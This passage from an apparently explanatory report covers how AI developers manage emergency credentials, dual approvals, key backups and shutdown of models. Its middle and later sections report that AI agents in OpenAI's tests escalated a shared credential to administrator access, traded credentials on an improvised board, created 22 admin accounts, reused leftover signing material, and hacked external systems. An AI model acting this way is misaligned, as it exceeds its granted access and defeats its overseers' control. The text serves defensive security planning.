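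The review also finds that the second credential should have been unnecessary. The servers needed an engineer's approval even to restart the release they had been running a minute earlier. From then on, the lab lets them do this automatically but still requires approval for any other release.

### Keeping emergency credentials away from AI agents

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that developers have begun to rely on AI in security work and that the company expects models to do most of it soon. An AI agent helping with an outage can read thousands of log entries in the time an engineer needs to read a few, so giving it the emergency credential as well may seem natural.

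The Hugging Face incident is a strong argument against doing so. Many of OpenAI's test runs used the same shared credential for an internal software service. OpenAI found that agents used a flaw in the service to turn this credential into administrator access. The agents exchanged other credentials through an improvised message board, and responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created. In another run, agents obtained access tokens for the cloud service where OpenAI stores secrets.

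Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta have said their models also hacked real systems during testing before release. The incident in OpenAI's tests shows that agents can find and share credentials that nobody meant them to use. OpenAI ran those tests without some of the safeguards it uses in its products, so they don't measure how often an agent would misuse a credential during ordinary maintenance.

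An online password vault is a poor place for a credential that opens weight storage, because an agent that breaks into the vault can take it. A hardware key in a safe is much better protected, since an agent can't copy it over a network. The key's PIN also has to stay out of documents, chat messages and screen recordings that agents can search.

Responders who rotate credentials after an incident involving agents also have to replace any key that can create new credentials, and search shared storage for copies of it. Agents from a different OpenAI model found secret signing material that earlier agents had left in a storage area and used it to create a new administrator credential, which a password change would not have prevented.

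During an outage, an agent can work from a copy of the logs, suggest a cause and draft a repair. A person then checks both and carries out the repair from a workstation where no agent is running. The person should use a signed repair program where possible, because a tired engineer may approve a 300-line script without understanding it. The incident record should include the agent's suggestion, so that a reviewer can tell whether a mistake came from the person or from the agent's advice. If the emergency involves a model that may be misbehaving, responders should get advice from a different model or work without one.

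An agent should also never count as one of the two people in a dual authorization. Otherwise, one person who controls the agent could supply both approvals. Approvers should confirm each request by calling the requester on a known number, because an agent can write a convincing message in an engineer's name.

These rules slow the response, and an attack by other agents may move faster than people can. In the Hugging Face incident, the agents went from running code on one part of the company's systems to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in under 13 hours. A developer can let automated monitors stop a suspicious workload using the monitors' own identities, without an emergency credential. OpenAI is building a system that ends an evaluation if the staff it pages don't respond within a short time. A false alarm would interrupt work without exposing the weights.

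The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues does not yet settle these questions. It treats a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, and many of its defenses against states would also hinder such a model, but it leaves specific measures to later versions.

### Collusion, lost keys and delayed shutdowns

Two approvers can collude, and this matters more for weights than for most data because a theft cannot be undone. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders from the threats its 2025 standard was designed to stop. Its definition of them covers anyone who has access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access, so it would cover everyone who could use an emergency path to those systems. Anthropic said it would keep improving its defenses against such insiders.

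Adding a third approver would make collusion harder but, as the earlier threshold calculations show, would also make emergency access slower and less reliable, so it is usually better to limit what two colluding approvers can do. If neither can change the egress limit, they can copy at most 1.8 percent of the example model over the network in an hour of emergency access. If neither holds a decryption key, they can't read even a complete copy. To get around these restrictions, they would have to recruit someone from the network team or a key custodian, who would ideally work under a different manager.

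The egress limit doesn't stop two people from copying the weights to a drive and carrying it out of the building. The 2 TB of weights would fit on a pocket-sized drive, and copying them at 500 MB a second would take a little over an hour. A developer therefore also needs to encrypt the stored weights, disable unused ports on its machines, and have guards check what people carry out.

Strict control of the keys can also cause the developer to lose the weights. If the only decryption key is in one hardware module and that module fails, the weights are as unrecoverable as if someone had deleted them. A module that erases its keys when it detects tampering could erase them after a clumsy repair. An intruder might also destroy the key to harm the developer.

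A second module at another site greatly reduces this risk, as long as no single fault can disable both. But it also gives thieves another target, so it needs its own custodians and the same protection as the first. The emergency role for key recovery should not be able to delete keys, and any deletion should take effect only after a waiting period of several days, during which another custodian can cancel it.

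The developer also has to test that the backup works. It can encrypt a harmless file with a test key, back up that key the same way as the real one, and ask the custodians to restore the test key to a spare module once a year. This tests the custodians and equipment without exposing the weights. To confirm that the backup of the real key is intact, the second module can decrypt a small test file that the developer encrypted earlier with the real key.

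A third objection is that strict rules could delay the shutdown of a dangerous model. If stopping it required two custodians and a trip to a safe, the model could keep causing harm for an hour before they arrived. But stopping a model doesn't require access to its weights, so it doesn't need the same controls. One authorized person should be able to stop a model immediately, from their own account or with a physical switch that works when sign-in is down, though restarting it should take two people.

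If a model is easy to stop, a disgruntled employee could cause an outage, and some customers may depend on the model for urgent work. But the employee's name would be in the log, and the developer could restart the service within minutes, whereas it may be unable to undo what a dangerous model does in an hour. A responder who is unsure can limit disruption from false alarms by first cutting the model's access to tools and networks and leaving it otherwise running.

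OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors flag concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, its staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. An hour could therefore pass before anyone stops the model, even if custodians add no delay.

Quick access to a stop button doesn't help if nobody decides to use it. On June 27, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity in its research network. Responders traced it to the evaluation, but the on-call staff advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. OpenAI now plans to define which behavior requires escalation and who can decide to pause or end an activity.

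The person who stops a model also needs a complete list of where it is running. OpenAI's staff reported all workloads from the research models' family shut down by July 23, but later found another version with little traffic and shut it down on July 29. A developer can test the list in a drill by starting a harmless model in an unusual place, asking the person on call to stop every copy, and checking whether that one is still running.
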